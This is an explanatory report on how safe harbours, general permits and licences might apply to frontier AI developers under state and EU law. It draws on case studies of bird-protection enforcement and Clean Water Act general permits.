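# Safe harbours, general permits and licences for frontier AI developers

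## What a regulator can offer, and what it asks in return

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from a stated legal consequence if the firm meets stated conditions. Regulators use safe harbours, permits and licences to get safer conduct from firms. The firm takes on duties, such as writing a safety plan or paying for an outside audit, and in return gets a lighter penalty, a better position in court, or permission to do what the law would otherwise forbid. American agencies have made such bargains with power companies, builders on wetlands and operators of nuclear plants. The companies that train the most capable AI models are newer candidates. OpenAI argued openly for licensing such models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS. The laws that American states have passed since then are much milder than licensing.

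### Which firms count as frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for "frontier developers", and all three now use the same thresholds for training compute and revenue. California's SB 53 (full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

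The revenue line affects both a developer's duties and whether it can be fined. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the firm assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties under the chapter but faces no fine under it.

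California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final amendment to that state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law starts on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) copies California's thresholds. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also starts on 1 January 2027 and requires an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). There is no federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, which would use the same 10^26 threshold, was still a bill in late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

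The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and there is no revenue test. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, any company that has trained a model with that much computation and deployed it in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Office can also designate smaller models as subject to them.

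These thresholds cover a handful of companies, though the exact number is hard to establish. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen more between the European and American thresholds. But Kodama and Chen list Google and Anthropic alongside those two as firms under Californian and EU rules. Epoch's estimates are probably low, since outsiders have to infer how much compute was used to train most models.

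### Negligence, strict liability and the effect of obeying the rules

A developer might want protection from lawsuits as well as from state fines. People harmed by a firm can usually sue in tort, the branch of law under which courts award damages for civil wrongs. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it caused, however much care it took.

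Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, names the doctrines through which regulation affects such suits: negligence per se, the regulatory compliance defence and pre-emption (the displacement of state law by federal law). *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American case law, treats a firm as negligent per se if it violates, without excuse, a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. A reasonable attempt to comply counts as an excuse.

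Under the usual common-law rule, meeting a legal minimum is evidence that a firm took care, but it does not bar a suit. The rule goes back at least to the Supreme Court's 1892 opinion in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*. The reason for it is that a legislature writes for the general case, while a careful firm may know of a danger in its own operations that the statute missed.

The rule has held up in modern technology cases. Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. The second finding is hard to reconcile with negligence per se, perhaps partly because many technical standards are not statutes. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes a similar traditional position for design-defect claims, in which courts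 admit evidence of compliance and give it weight but do not treat it as conclusive. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court departed from this position in late 2023 by declaring such evidence broadly inadmissible in product cases, so a manufacturer there may not be able to tell the jury that it followed the regulations.

Critics of the common-law rule want compliance to count for more. They argue that because juries disagree with each other, a firm that followed one rulebook in good faith can still face many inconsistent standards and a ruinous award, and may abandon useful work as a result. The usual reply, found in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), is that tort suits let people argue for a higher standard when a case calls for one, and can serve as a second means of enforcement beside the regulator. This reply seems stronger for frontier AI than for most industries,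 at least for now, because the state laws consist largely of duties to publish and report. A court can learn little about whether a plan was any good from the fact that the firm published it.

The state laws do not change the common-law rule. Section 5(c) of SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those under other law and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's act has the same clause, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. A developer could comply fully in all three states and gain no protection against a claim for damages.

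### The protections, from weakest to strongest

A legislature that wanted to offer more has several instruments to choose from.

| Protection | How it works | What a claimant suing in negligence must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency in enforcement | The regulator forgoes or reduces a penalty | Carelessness, causation and loss, just as without the scheme |
| Evidence of care | The firm may show that it complied, and the court decides what weight to give this | The same, against a defendant with a better story |
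| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the firm took reasonable care | The same, with enough proof of carelessness to overturn the assumption |
| Affirmative defence | The claim fails if the firm proves that it met the scheme's conditions | The same, and the claimant must also defeat the firm's proof |
| Cap on damages | The firm pays no more than a fixed sum | The same, but the award stops at the cap |
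| Immunity | The claim fails even if the firm was careless | That the firm broke a condition of the immunity, or that an exception applies |

The frontier laws already contain a few of the weaker protections. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also allows deemed compliance, in which a firm satisfies one law by satisfying another. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule, and a developer that declares it intends to follow that rule, and does so, has met the state's reporting duty. The engrossed Illinois bill extends deemed compliance to the whole act, provided the federal rule also requires independent audits. These provisions protect a firm from the state's attorney general but do not affect a victim's lawsuit.

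The value of a rebuttable presumption of care depends on how much proof it takes to overturn. A claimant in negligence already has to prove carelessness, so if ordinary evidence is enough to overturn the presumption, its main effect is to stop a jury from inferring carelessness from the accident itself. If the statute requires clear and convincing evidence, or proof of gross negligence, the presumption could end most suits.

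The ranking also assumes a negligence claim. Under pure strict liability, the court does not consider how careful the firm was, so evidence of care and a presumption of care do not help, and only the last three protections in the table do. Product claims fall somewhere between, because the firm can use its compliance to argue that the design was not defective.

The cap's place in the order is debatable. A $500 million cap would not reduce the award to a claimant who lost $10 million, but it would cut the award to claimants who together lost $2 billion by three-quarters. An affirmative defence can defeat both claims entirely, but only if the firm proves that it met the conditions, perhaps years later and with incomplete records. The defence's value also depends on what those conditions are. If the firm must prove that it took reasonable care, it may be worse off than under an ordinary negligence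 rule.

### Plans, general permits and licences

A regulator can offer the same protection through quite different procedures. They vary in whether the regulator decides before or after the firm acts, whether it decides for a class of firms or only one, and whether the firm may decline.

A good-faith plan is a set of precautions that a firm adopts voluntarily and that the regulator rewards with leniency or trust. The important decision comes after something has gone wrong, when an official must choose whether to pursue that particular firm. A firm may decline to write a plan, but it then faces the ordinary risk of prosecution.

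Permits authorise activity in advance. In *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl describe them as the process by which agencies decide whether to allow actions that the law otherwise prohibits. An agency writes a general permit once for a class of activity, and any firm that meets the conditions may use it. Some of the US Army Corps of Engineers' general permits for filling wetlands require no paperwork. An agency grants a specific permit to one applicant after examining its application, which at the extreme can involve thousands of pages and months of review. Biber and Ruhl think general permits suit harms that are individually small or fairly uniform, and specific permits suit harms that are large and vary with the circumstances. A firm that declines a general permit must seek a specific one or forgo the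 activity.

A licence is a specific permit that an AI developer must hold before it may develop or release a model. The regulator decides in advance whether to grant one to each firm, and a developer that declines one must stay out of the business.

Actual statutes do not always fit these definitions. Section 1428 of New York's act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. This has the form of a licence, but in practice it is closer to a general permit with a registration form, because the contents listed for the statement are names, addresses, owners and points of contact, none of which concerns the safety of a model. The engrossed Illinois text contains the same prohibition, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a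 filing, so a company with revenues above $500 million would owe $365,000, plus any unpaid fees, for a full year without one.

### When a firm will accept the bargain

If a scheme is voluntary, a firm will join when the expected liability that the scheme removes exceeds the added cost of compliance. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a serious harm, *D* the damages, and *q* the probability that a court holds the firm liable for them. The firm's expected liability is *p* × *q* × *D* a year. If the scheme removes a share *s* of this and adds *C* to yearly costs, the firm joins when

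*s* × *p* × *q* × *D* > *C*.

For example, suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion harm and, if it did, a 50% chance that a court would hold it liable. Its expected liability is 0.01 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $10 million a year. If the scheme offers immunity (so *s* is 1) and compliance costs $6 million a year, the developer joins and is $4 million a year better off.

Weaker protections may not be enough to persuade a firm to join. If a presumption of care lowered the chance of liability from 50% to 30%, it would remove $4 million of expected liability, which is less than the $6 million cost of joining, so the firm would decline. The chance would have to fall below 20% for the firm to gain by joining. A $500 million cap would reduce expected liability by $7.5 million, to $2.5 million, so the firm would accept. Leniency over fines is worth even less at current levels.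 California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a firm would have to expect more than six maximum fines a year before leniency alone outweighed the $6 million cost.

The calculation should include only the *added* cost of complying with the scheme. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a scheme that demanded the same framework would cost them almost nothing, and the public would be giving legal protection in exchange for precautions it already had. The example also simplifies by holding the 50% fixed. Under negligence law, a firm's own precautions lower its chance of losing in court, which makes any legal protection less valuable to it.

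Whether the public gains is a separate question from whether the firm joins. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the $6 million of precautions cuts the yearly chance of the harm from 1% to 0.6%. That prevents $8 million of expected harm, so the precautions are worth taking. The bargain induces the firm to take them, but liability alone would not, because a firm that expects to lose in court only half the time would save just $4 million in expected damages.

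Suppose the firm then discovers a further measure, costing $1 million, that would cut the chance by another 0.2 percentage points and prevent $4 million of expected harm. If the firm still faced lawsuits, it would adopt the measure because doing so would save it $2 million in expected liability, but with immunity it has no liability to save. Concern for its reputation or pressure from its staff may still lead it to act, but the law no longer gives it a financial reason to take any precaution that the regulator did not include in the conditions.

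## Bird deaths at power lines and wind farms: from voluntary plans to permits

Power lines electrocute hawks and eagles, and wind turbine blades strike birds in flight. The main American law against killing such birds is the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, a criminal statute that the US Fish and Wildlife Service enforces. For years the Service treated accidental deaths at industrial sites as crimes, but told firms it would be lenient if they took precautions. It has twice tried to replace that understanding with permits for migratory birds in general, but has succeeded only for eagles, under a separate law.

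### A crime without a permit

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act makes it illegal to pursue, hunt, capture, kill or "take" a migratory bird "by any means or in any manner" unless regulations allow it. According to Tsang and Ward's 2022 legal review for Congress, *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)*, the Act protects 1,093 species. An ordinary violation is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $15,000, up to six months in jail, or both.

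"Incidental take" is the legal term for deaths that result from a lawful activity but are not its purpose. Courts disagree about whether the Act covers them. Tsang and Ward report that the federal appeals courts for the Second and Tenth Circuits, which include New York and Wyoming, have held that it does and that prosecutors need not prove intent. The Fifth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits, which include Texas, Minnesota and California, have held that the Act covers only purposeful conduct such as hunting and poaching. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

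The dispute is over whether the verbs "take" and "kill" cover accidental deaths. The preamble to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Regulations Governing Take of Migratory Birds* (2021), a rule from the last weeks of the first Trump administration, argues that they cover only deliberate acts. It reasons that words in a list should have related meanings, and that the other verbs in this list, "pursue", "hunt" and "capture", all describe deliberate acts. On this view, "by any means or in any manner" covers any method of deliberately taking or killing birds, such as a shotgun, a bow or poison, but does not extend the law to accidents.

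A federal judge in New York had rejected this reading in 2020. She thought that the phrase plainly covered any means of killing, and that on the narrow reading "kill" added nothing to "hunt" and "take". The Service replied that a farmer who puts out poisoned bait to protect crops kills birds without hunting them or gaining possession of them. This example shows that "kill" can add something on the narrow reading, but it hardly proves that Congress meant the word to cover only such cases.

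An earlier government opinion had also argued that if the misdemeanour is one of strict liability, requiring no intent, then any act that kills a bird must be an offence. This is a weaker argument for the broad reading, because a law can punish a hunter who shoots the wrong species by mistake without also punishing a power company when a bird dies on its wires.

Where the broad reading held, a large utility could not realistically obey the law. A long enough power line will kill some birds however carefully the company builds it, and there was no permit specifically for such deaths. The Service could issue "special purpose" permits, but an applicant had to show a benefit to the birds, an important research reason or some other compelling justification. The armed forces got their own authorisation for training exercises after Congress acted in 2002, but power companies and wind farms had nothing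 similar.

In *United States v. Apollo Energies* (2010), the Tenth Circuit gave firms a little relief by ruling that they could be convicted only if they had some notice that their equipment could kill birds. But most utilities had known about electrocutions for decades. The Act also gives private citizens no right to sue violators, unlike the Endangered Species Act, so a firm's legal risk depended almost entirely on how federal officials chose to enforce the law.

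### What a voluntary plan offered

Power companies responded with avian protection plans, good-faith plans to reduce bird deaths. They did so partly because of the case of Moon Lake Electric Association, a rural cooperative that pleaded guilty in 1999 after its lines electrocuted eagles and hawks. In 2005 the Service and a utility industry committee published joint guidelines for such plans. A utility that followed them would adopt a company policy on birds, train its crews and set design standards for new poles, such as spacing wires so that an eagle could not touch two at once. It would then record the dead birds its staff found, work out which lines were most dangerous and refit those. Each utility wrote its own plan and largely decided how quickly to carry it out.

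In 2012 the Service published guidelines for wind farms on land, with up to five stages. A developer would first screen a region for obvious conflicts with wildlife, look more closely at particular sites, and then carry out field surveys to predict how many birds the turbines would kill. Once the turbines were running, the developer would search for carcasses. If deaths were worse than predicted, it might have to do further studies and change how it ran the site. It was supposed to consult the Service throughout, and to consider abandoning a site that looked too dangerous to wildlife.

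In return, the Service said it would take a developer's cooperation fully into account when deciding whether to refer a case for prosecution, and that only its chief of law enforcement or someone more senior would make that decision. It also warned in the same guidelines that it could not absolve a company of liability.

The Biden administration extended this approach to other industries in October 2021 through Director's Order 225, an instruction to staff. Firms that followed "beneficial practices" for avoiding bird deaths would not be an enforcement priority, according to a timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2025). Officers would focus on deaths from activities that were already illegal, and on foreseeable deaths at firms that had neglected those practices. Shannon Estenoz, then an assistant secretary at the Interior Department, told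 reporters that pursuing every incidental death would be neither effective nor judicious (Doyle, *Interior restores migratory bird protections*, 2021).

All this amounted to a promise of lenient enforcement, the weakest protection a regulator can offer. A utility with an exemplary plan still committed a misdemeanour when its lines killed a hawk, because taking care is no defence to a strict-liability crime. The Justice Department, which prosecutes the cases the Service refers to it, had made no such promise. A new director can also rescind a director's order without public notice or comment.

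A plan could even worsen a firm's legal position, because the firm had to log dead birds. The log was evidence of violations, and it gave the firm the notice that the Tenth Circuit had required.

In 2022 ESI Energy, a subsidiary of the power company NextEra, pleaded guilty in Wyoming to charges under the Act. It admitted to the deaths of 150 bald and golden eagles since 2012 at 50 of its 154 wind farms, and turbine blades had struck 136 of the birds (Brendan Brown, 2026, *A wind operator with 154 farms in the United States*). The company paid more than $8 million in fines and restitution and accepted five years' probation. It also agreed to pay $29,623 for each further eagle its turbines killed during probation, about twice the maximum fine for a single misdemeanour.

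The settlement worked rather like a specific permit, with a price per bird that prosecutors negotiated after the fact. ESI could have applied for eagle permits before its turbines started killing eagles, but it did not. No such permit was available to firms whose turbines killed hawks or songbirds.

### The permits of 2015 and 2021

The Service first proposed creating one in 2015. Perkins Coie's *Fish and Wildlife Service Launches Regulatory Initiative on Migratory Bird Incidental* describes a scheme with general permits for specified industry sectors and individual permits for all other projects. Federal agencies would sign agreements with the Service instead. The sectors under consideration included oil-field waste pits, gas flares, communication towers and power lines. These sectors suited general permits because the precautions are much the same from one site to the next. For example,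 a company can put netting over a waste pit in Oklahoma or in North Dakota.

Industry mainly objected to treating accidental deaths as crimes at all. The Fifth Circuit accepted that objection the same year, in a case against the oil company CITGO. For a firm in Texas, a permit would therefore have meant new costs in return for protection from a charge that was likely to fail anyway. In a 2017 legal opinion quoted by Doyle, Daniel Jorjani, a senior Interior Department lawyer, complained that the broad reading of the law "hangs the sword of Damocles" over lawful and productive activity. That description is fair, but a permit would also have removed the threat, while still protecting the birds.

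Conservation groups had wanted something stricter than voluntary guidelines for some time. In 2011 the American Bird Conservancy petitioned the Interior Department to make permits mandatory for wind farms. A permit also has a drawback for these groups, because it legalises deaths that would otherwise be crimes, so its value to them depends heavily on its conditions.

The 2015 proposal had produced no rule by December 2017, when Jorjani's opinion removed the reason for having one. The Service tried again in October 2021, considering exceptions for some activities, general permits for others and individual permits for the rest, as Tsang and Ward describe. It sent a draft to the White House for review, then withdrew it in December 2023, citing a need to consider additional "technical comments".

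In October 2024 Representatives Jared Huffman, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced a bill to write the ban on incidental take into the statute, with civil penalties and a permit system. It did not pass. The second Trump administration cancelled the rulemaking in April 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Allows Migratory Bird Killings, Cancels Further Protection* (2025) reported. Neither attempt was finished before the administration that began it left office.

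### General permits for eagles

The Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act also protects eagles. Its criminal penalties apply to anyone who kills an eagle "knowingly, or with wanton disregard for the consequences", which is harder for prosecutors to meet than strict liability. The Service had offered specific permits for incidental take under this law since 2009, but each required its own review. In February 2024, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Permits for Incidental Take of Eagles and Eagle Nests* (2024) added general permits for wind farms, power lines, activities that disturb breeding bald eagles, and the removal of bald eagle nests.

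The Service does not examine each application for a general permit. It explained in a supporting statement for the rule (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024) that it had already judged these activities compatible with preserving eagles, so an applicant need only accept the standard conditions. Under the proposed rule, according to North American Windpower's *Eagle Update*, firms would certify their own eligibility, register and automatically get a five-year permit.

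A wind farm qualifies for a general permit if it is where eagles are relatively scarce and its turbines are at least 660 feet from any bald eagle nest and two miles from any golden eagle nest. Its operator pays an application fee and an administration fee, part of which funds the Service's monitoring of eagle deaths across the programme. The operator must also train its staff to look for dead eagles and report them, and must pay for measures that save eagles elsewhere, such as refitting dangerous power poles. An operator that finds four dead eagles of one species during the permit cannot get another general permit and must apply for a specific one. Power companies must build new lines to bird-safe standards and refit old poles.

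Many wind companies have signed up, but few utilities have. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Current Eagle Take General Permits* (2026), dated 6 August, lists more than 130 permits for wind farms and only five for power lines. The counts are not quite comparable, because a wind permit usually covers one project while a power-line permit can cover a utility's lines across several states. Still, five is a small number for a country with thousands of utilities. Perhaps most of them thought their avian protection plans gave them enough protection, or did not want to commit to a refitting programme.

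In early 2025 the Service stopped issuing eagle permits for wind farms, though it continued to issue them for other activities, including power lines. Wind and solar developers sued in December 2025. The next month the Service resumed issuing wind permits without explanation and granted 34 in two weeks, according to National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026).

During the freeze, the Interior Department told the Service to refer violations of the eagle law for possible prosecution. The developers allege in a lawsuit that some companies tried to apply for permits, learned that the Service had stopped processing applications, and then received enforcement letters for lacking a permit. They also allege that the Service abandoned its longstanding leniency towards wind farms that followed best practices, and that it often based penalties on deaths the companies had reported themselves.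 If these allegations are accurate, operators who acted in good faith were worse off for being open with the Service.

Firms that had obtained general permits in 2024 fared better. Most of those permits run until the end of 2028, and they protect the holder from enforcement for deaths within the authorised limits. The Service asked permit holders for their records but could not end their protection simply by changing its priorities.

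### Where the law stands now

The government's reading of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act has changed repeatedly since 2017. The dates below come from the Harvard timeline.

| Date | What happened | Is accidental killing a crime under the resulting position? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The Interior Department issues a legal opinion in the last days of the Obama administration | Yes |
| December 2017 | Jorjani's opinion replaces it | No |
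| August 2020 | The federal court in New York strikes down Jorjani's opinion | Yes |
| January 2021 | The Service adopts the narrow reading as a formal rule | No |
| March to October 2021 | The Biden administration withdraws the opinion and then revokes the rule | Yes |
| April 2025 | The Interior Department reinstates Jorjani's opinion | No, with an exception for part of New York |

The Department of the Interior made the latest change in a memorandum of about a page, *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025). It cites President Trump's order on energy production and criticises the government for dropping its appeal in 2021 before a higher court could review the New York ruling. The memorandum makes Jorjani's opinion binding on the whole department, except for actions within the New York court's own district. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Incidental Take* (2026),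 a set of slides for a meeting with tribes in May 2026, confirms that this remained the agency's position and that it had also rescinded Director's Order 225.

Officials have not applied the narrow reading evenly. In July 2025 the Interior Department said it would study whether bird deaths at wind farms counted as "incidental" takings under the Act, although its own opinion holds that incidental takings are lawful. In Bloomberg Government's *Advocates See Trump's Move to Kill Wind as Legally Vulnerable*, Travis Annatoyn, a former Interior lawyer, said such cases would be "tough sells" in court. For other industries the trend is towards less liability. Matthew Brown's *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Service told its staff to apply a similar test of intent under the Endangered Species Act.

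Firms still do not have immunity, because the opinion binds the department but not the courts, and Congress has not changed the statute. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a new administration could in principle revive the broad reading and prosecute a company in Wyoming for birds that died in 2026. The company would argue that it had relied on the government's stated view of the law, and might well win.

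### Why the plans lost their value

The American Bird Conservancy argues in *Weakened Migratory Bird Treaty Act Is a Major Setback for Wildlife Conservation* that energy and utility companies "no longer have any incentive" to protect birds at their facilities. This is slightly overstated, because a bird that touches two wires can cause a power cut, which utilities would rather avoid whatever the law requires. The eagle law also still applies, and many of the precautions that save eagles also save hawks. But utilities would have had these reasons to act without any promise from the Service.

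The legal incentive disappeared. If accidental deaths are lawful, a firm's expected liability is close to zero, so leniency is worth almost nothing, less than the cost of even a cheap plan. A general permit for hawks and songbirds would have had the same weakness, since few firms would pay for permission to do something already legal. Eagle permits kept their value because killing an eagle could still lead to penalties, and wind developers went to court to get these permits.

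## General permits for water pollution and wetlands

General permits are the usual form of permission under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution. The Act forbids anyone to discharge pollutants into federally protected waters without a permit. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt some kinds of stormwater runoff because it did not think it could issue individual permits to hundreds of thousands of sources. Environmentalists sued and suggested general permits instead, and in 1977 a federal appeals court agreed that EPA could use them. By 2013 general permits covered about 95% of the sources in EPA's discharge programme.

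Two examples show how differently such permits can work. The EPA's Multi-Sector General Permit covers rain and snowmelt that run off industrial sites such as paper mills, scrapyards and landfills. The Army Corps of Engineers' Nationwide Permit 13 covers seawalls, bulkheads (upright retaining walls along a shore) and other structures that stop a bank from eroding.

### From draft to coverage

The Clean Water Act allows general permits for putting fill into wetlands and other waters only if the activities are similar in nature and do minimal environmental harm, both individually and together. No permit may last more than five years. *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) reports that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers proposed the latest round in June 2025, took comments for 30 days, heard from more than 450 states, tribes, organisations and individuals, and issued 57 permits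 in January 2026. They run from 15 March 2026 to 15 March 2031.

Opponents can sue over a permit once the agency has issued it. An industry coalition challenged EPA's 2000 stormwater permit, and environmental groups challenged the 2015 version. The public cannot later comment on individual uses of a nationwide permit, so the neighbours of a proposed seawall have no say unless the Corps decides the project needs an individual permit.

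EPA's *Multi-Sector General Permit (MSGP) for Stormwater Discharges Associated with Industrial Activity* (2024), the draft of the next stormwater permit, states that operators "are authorized to discharge" if they meet the conditions. To be covered, a factory files a notice of intent describing its operations, pollutants and plan for preventing pollution. It must also certify that it is eligible, including under rules that protect endangered species and historic sites. Coverage ordinarily begins 30 days later.

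About 2,200 facilities are covered by EPA's permit, according to *No Action Assurance for New Industrial Facilities Needing Stormwater Permit Coverage* (Hall, 2026), a memorandum by an EPA enforcement official. The number is small because most states run their own stormwater programmes. Each facility must carry out its plan, maintain its pollution controls, inspect the site, sample its runoff where required, correct any problems, and send EPA its data and an annual report.

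Nationwide Permit 13 is much less demanding. A landowner may build up to 500 feet of seawall along a bank, using an average of no more than one cubic yard of fill per foot of bank below the high-water line. Within those limits, the owner usually need not notify the Corps. The main exceptions are work in wetlands and other sensitive sites, and work that might affect endangered species or historic properties. To exceed the limits, an owner must notify the Corps and get a written waiver, and even with a waiver a bulkhead can be no longer than 1,000 feet.

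If the Corps does not respond to a notification under a nationwide permit within 45 days, the applicant can usually go ahead. The Corps handles about 25,000 notifications and voluntary requests for confirmation a year across its nationwide permits. In the 2024 fiscal year it took an average of 55 days to process one, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit. The average is above 45 days probably because some applicants, including those whose projects might affect endangered species, must wait for a written answer. More than 7,500 of that year's requests involved some form of consultation over such species.

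The Corps estimates that an applicant spends between $5,289 and $17,631 to get authorisation under a nationwide permit, and between $21,157 and $42,314 for an individual permit affecting up to three acres of wetland. These figures come from a 2001 study that the Corps adjusted for inflation, so they are rough. The comparison also exaggerates how much an applicant saves by using a nationwide permit, since projects that need individual permits tend to be larger and harder to assess.

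### Renewal and removal

Both agencies can require a firm to get an individual permit instead. If a project seems likely to cause more than minimal harm, a Corps district engineer can do this or add conditions to the project's authorisation. More senior engineers can suspend a nationwide permit throughout a region. Any interested person may ask EPA to require an individual permit for a particular site. But Biber and Ruhl (2016) point out in *The Permit Power Revisited* that few people will know there is anything to ask about unless they regularly read the notices of intent.

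Renewal can leave a gap in coverage if the agency doesn't finish a new permit before the old one expires. EPA published its draft stormwater permit in December 2024 and took comments until May 2025, but had not finished the permit when the existing one expired on 28 February 2026. Facilities that were already covered stayed covered automatically, under a clause quoted on the agency's web page *Stormwater Discharges from Industrial Activities*. New facilities could not get coverage under a general permit, and EPA expected about 90 of them to need it before the next permit took effect. They could apply for individual permits, but each application would require the same consultations as a new general permit, and those consultations can take six months to a year.

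States had less trouble. Idaho took comments on its stormwater permit from December 2025 to early February 2026 and published its replies with the final permit (Idaho DEQ's *DEQ Finalizes IPDES Multi-Sector General Permit (MSGP) for Industrial Stormwater Discharges*). Texas issued a new permit on 14 August 2026. Existing users had 90 days to update their plans, apply for renewal and pay a $100 fee, according to TCEQ's *Multi Sector General Permit (TXR050000) Renewal Period Begins* (2026).

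### What coverage protects against

A firm that complies with its permit has, with limited exceptions, complied with the Clean Water Act. This rule, which lawyers call the permit shield, comes from sections 402(k) and 404(p) and applies to both government enforcement and citizen suits. The protection is valuable because civil penalties can exceed $60,000 for each day of a violation and the Act, unlike the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, lets private citizens sue violators. A firm that breaches a condition loses the shield for that breach, and its own monitoring reports may be used as evidence against it.

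The shield does not block private claims for damages. Section 505(e) of the Act preserves people's other rights under statutes and common law, and under both agencies' rules a permit does not authorise injury to anyone else's property. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), Vermont landowners sued a New York paper mill that had a federal discharge permit. The Supreme Court held that they could bring a nuisance claim under New York's law, though not under Vermont's. A homeowner whose beach washed away because of a neighbour's seawall could likewise sue the neighbour, even if the Corps had authorised the seawall. A general permit therefore protects its holder only from liability under the Act, although Biber and Ruhl describe it as an invitation to act "without legal liability".

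In 2026, EPA gave the 90 or so new facilities weaker protection. Hall promised that the agency would not bring civil or administrative cases against them for discharging without a permit, provided they sent in the notice form and followed the expired permit's rules. The Fish and Wildlife Service made a similar promise of leniency to power companies and wind farms.

| Legal threat | Firm that complies with a general permit | New facility relying on EPA's 2026 promise |
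|---|---|---|
| Civil or administrative action by EPA | Protected by statute | Protected, but EPA may withdraw the promise at any time |
| Criminal prosecution under the Act | Protected by statute | Not protected |
| Citizen suit under the Act | Protected by statute | Not protected, because the facility has no permit |
| Private claim for damages | Not protected | Not protected |

A new scrapyard could therefore face a citizen suit that an established one nearby would defeat, even if both took the same precautions.

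### Epstein's attack on permits, and Biber and Ruhl's answer

Some critics object to permits of every kind. In the mid-1990s Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, attacked the "permit power", under which a legislature forbids an activity and then lets an agency allow it on terms the agency chooses. According to the 2014 original of *The Permit Power Revisited*, he called this "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power" and a "racket". Specific permits are especially open to this criticism, because a developer who cannot build without an official's approval may agree to almost anything the official asks for, even if it has little to do with the harm.

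Biber and Ruhl agree that the power is vast and open to abuse, but they think Epstein caricatured it and that general permits address many of his concerns. An agency sets the terms of a general permit before it knows who will use it, so it cannot easily single out one firm for concessions. To revoke the permit entirely, the agency may need public notice and comment. But a Corps engineer can still add conditions to a particular landowner's project or require an individual permit, which takes far longer to get.

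In their theory, permits lie on a spectrum between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. General permits are closer to exemptions, because the activity is allowed unless the agency withdraws its approval, and specific permits are closer to prohibitions. An agency that writes a general permit does most of its analysis at the start, and each later use requires little further work. An agency that uses specific permits can set up the programme quickly, but must then repeat the analysis for every applicant.

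Agencies can also choose something in between, for example by requiring users of a general permit to submit more information. But if officials examine and approve each use in detail, a court may decide that they are really issuing individual decisions and must follow the procedures for those. Courts have disagreed about when the public must get notice of a single project under a general permit.

Biber and Ruhl's default rules depend on how much harm an activity could do and how much that harm varies from case to case.

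| | Harm varies little | Harm varies a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | General permit | Something in between |
| **High risk** | Something in between | Specific permit |

The idea behind general permits is that an agency should examine cases individually only if doing so could reduce the harm, or increase the benefits, by enough to justify the cost. Individual review met that test for the Kendall Station power plant in Massachusetts. Regulators wrote a permit under which the plant sent steam across the Charles River to heat buildings in Boston, instead of releasing so much of its heat into the river. A general permit for power plants probably would not have included that. For a small boat ramp, by contrast, weeks of study would probably change very little.

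Seven considerations can justify a more general permit than the table suggests. For instance, specific permits might shut out small businesses, the agency might not need any new information, or political resistance might otherwise block the whole programme. Biber and Ruhl advise against relying on only one of these, particularly political resistance. They also treat permits as barriers to entry, arguing that the cost of a specific permit screens out activities not valuable enough to justify it. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, disagrees and would prefer a tax based on the harm, because money spent on paperwork is wasted, while a tax transfers it to the public.

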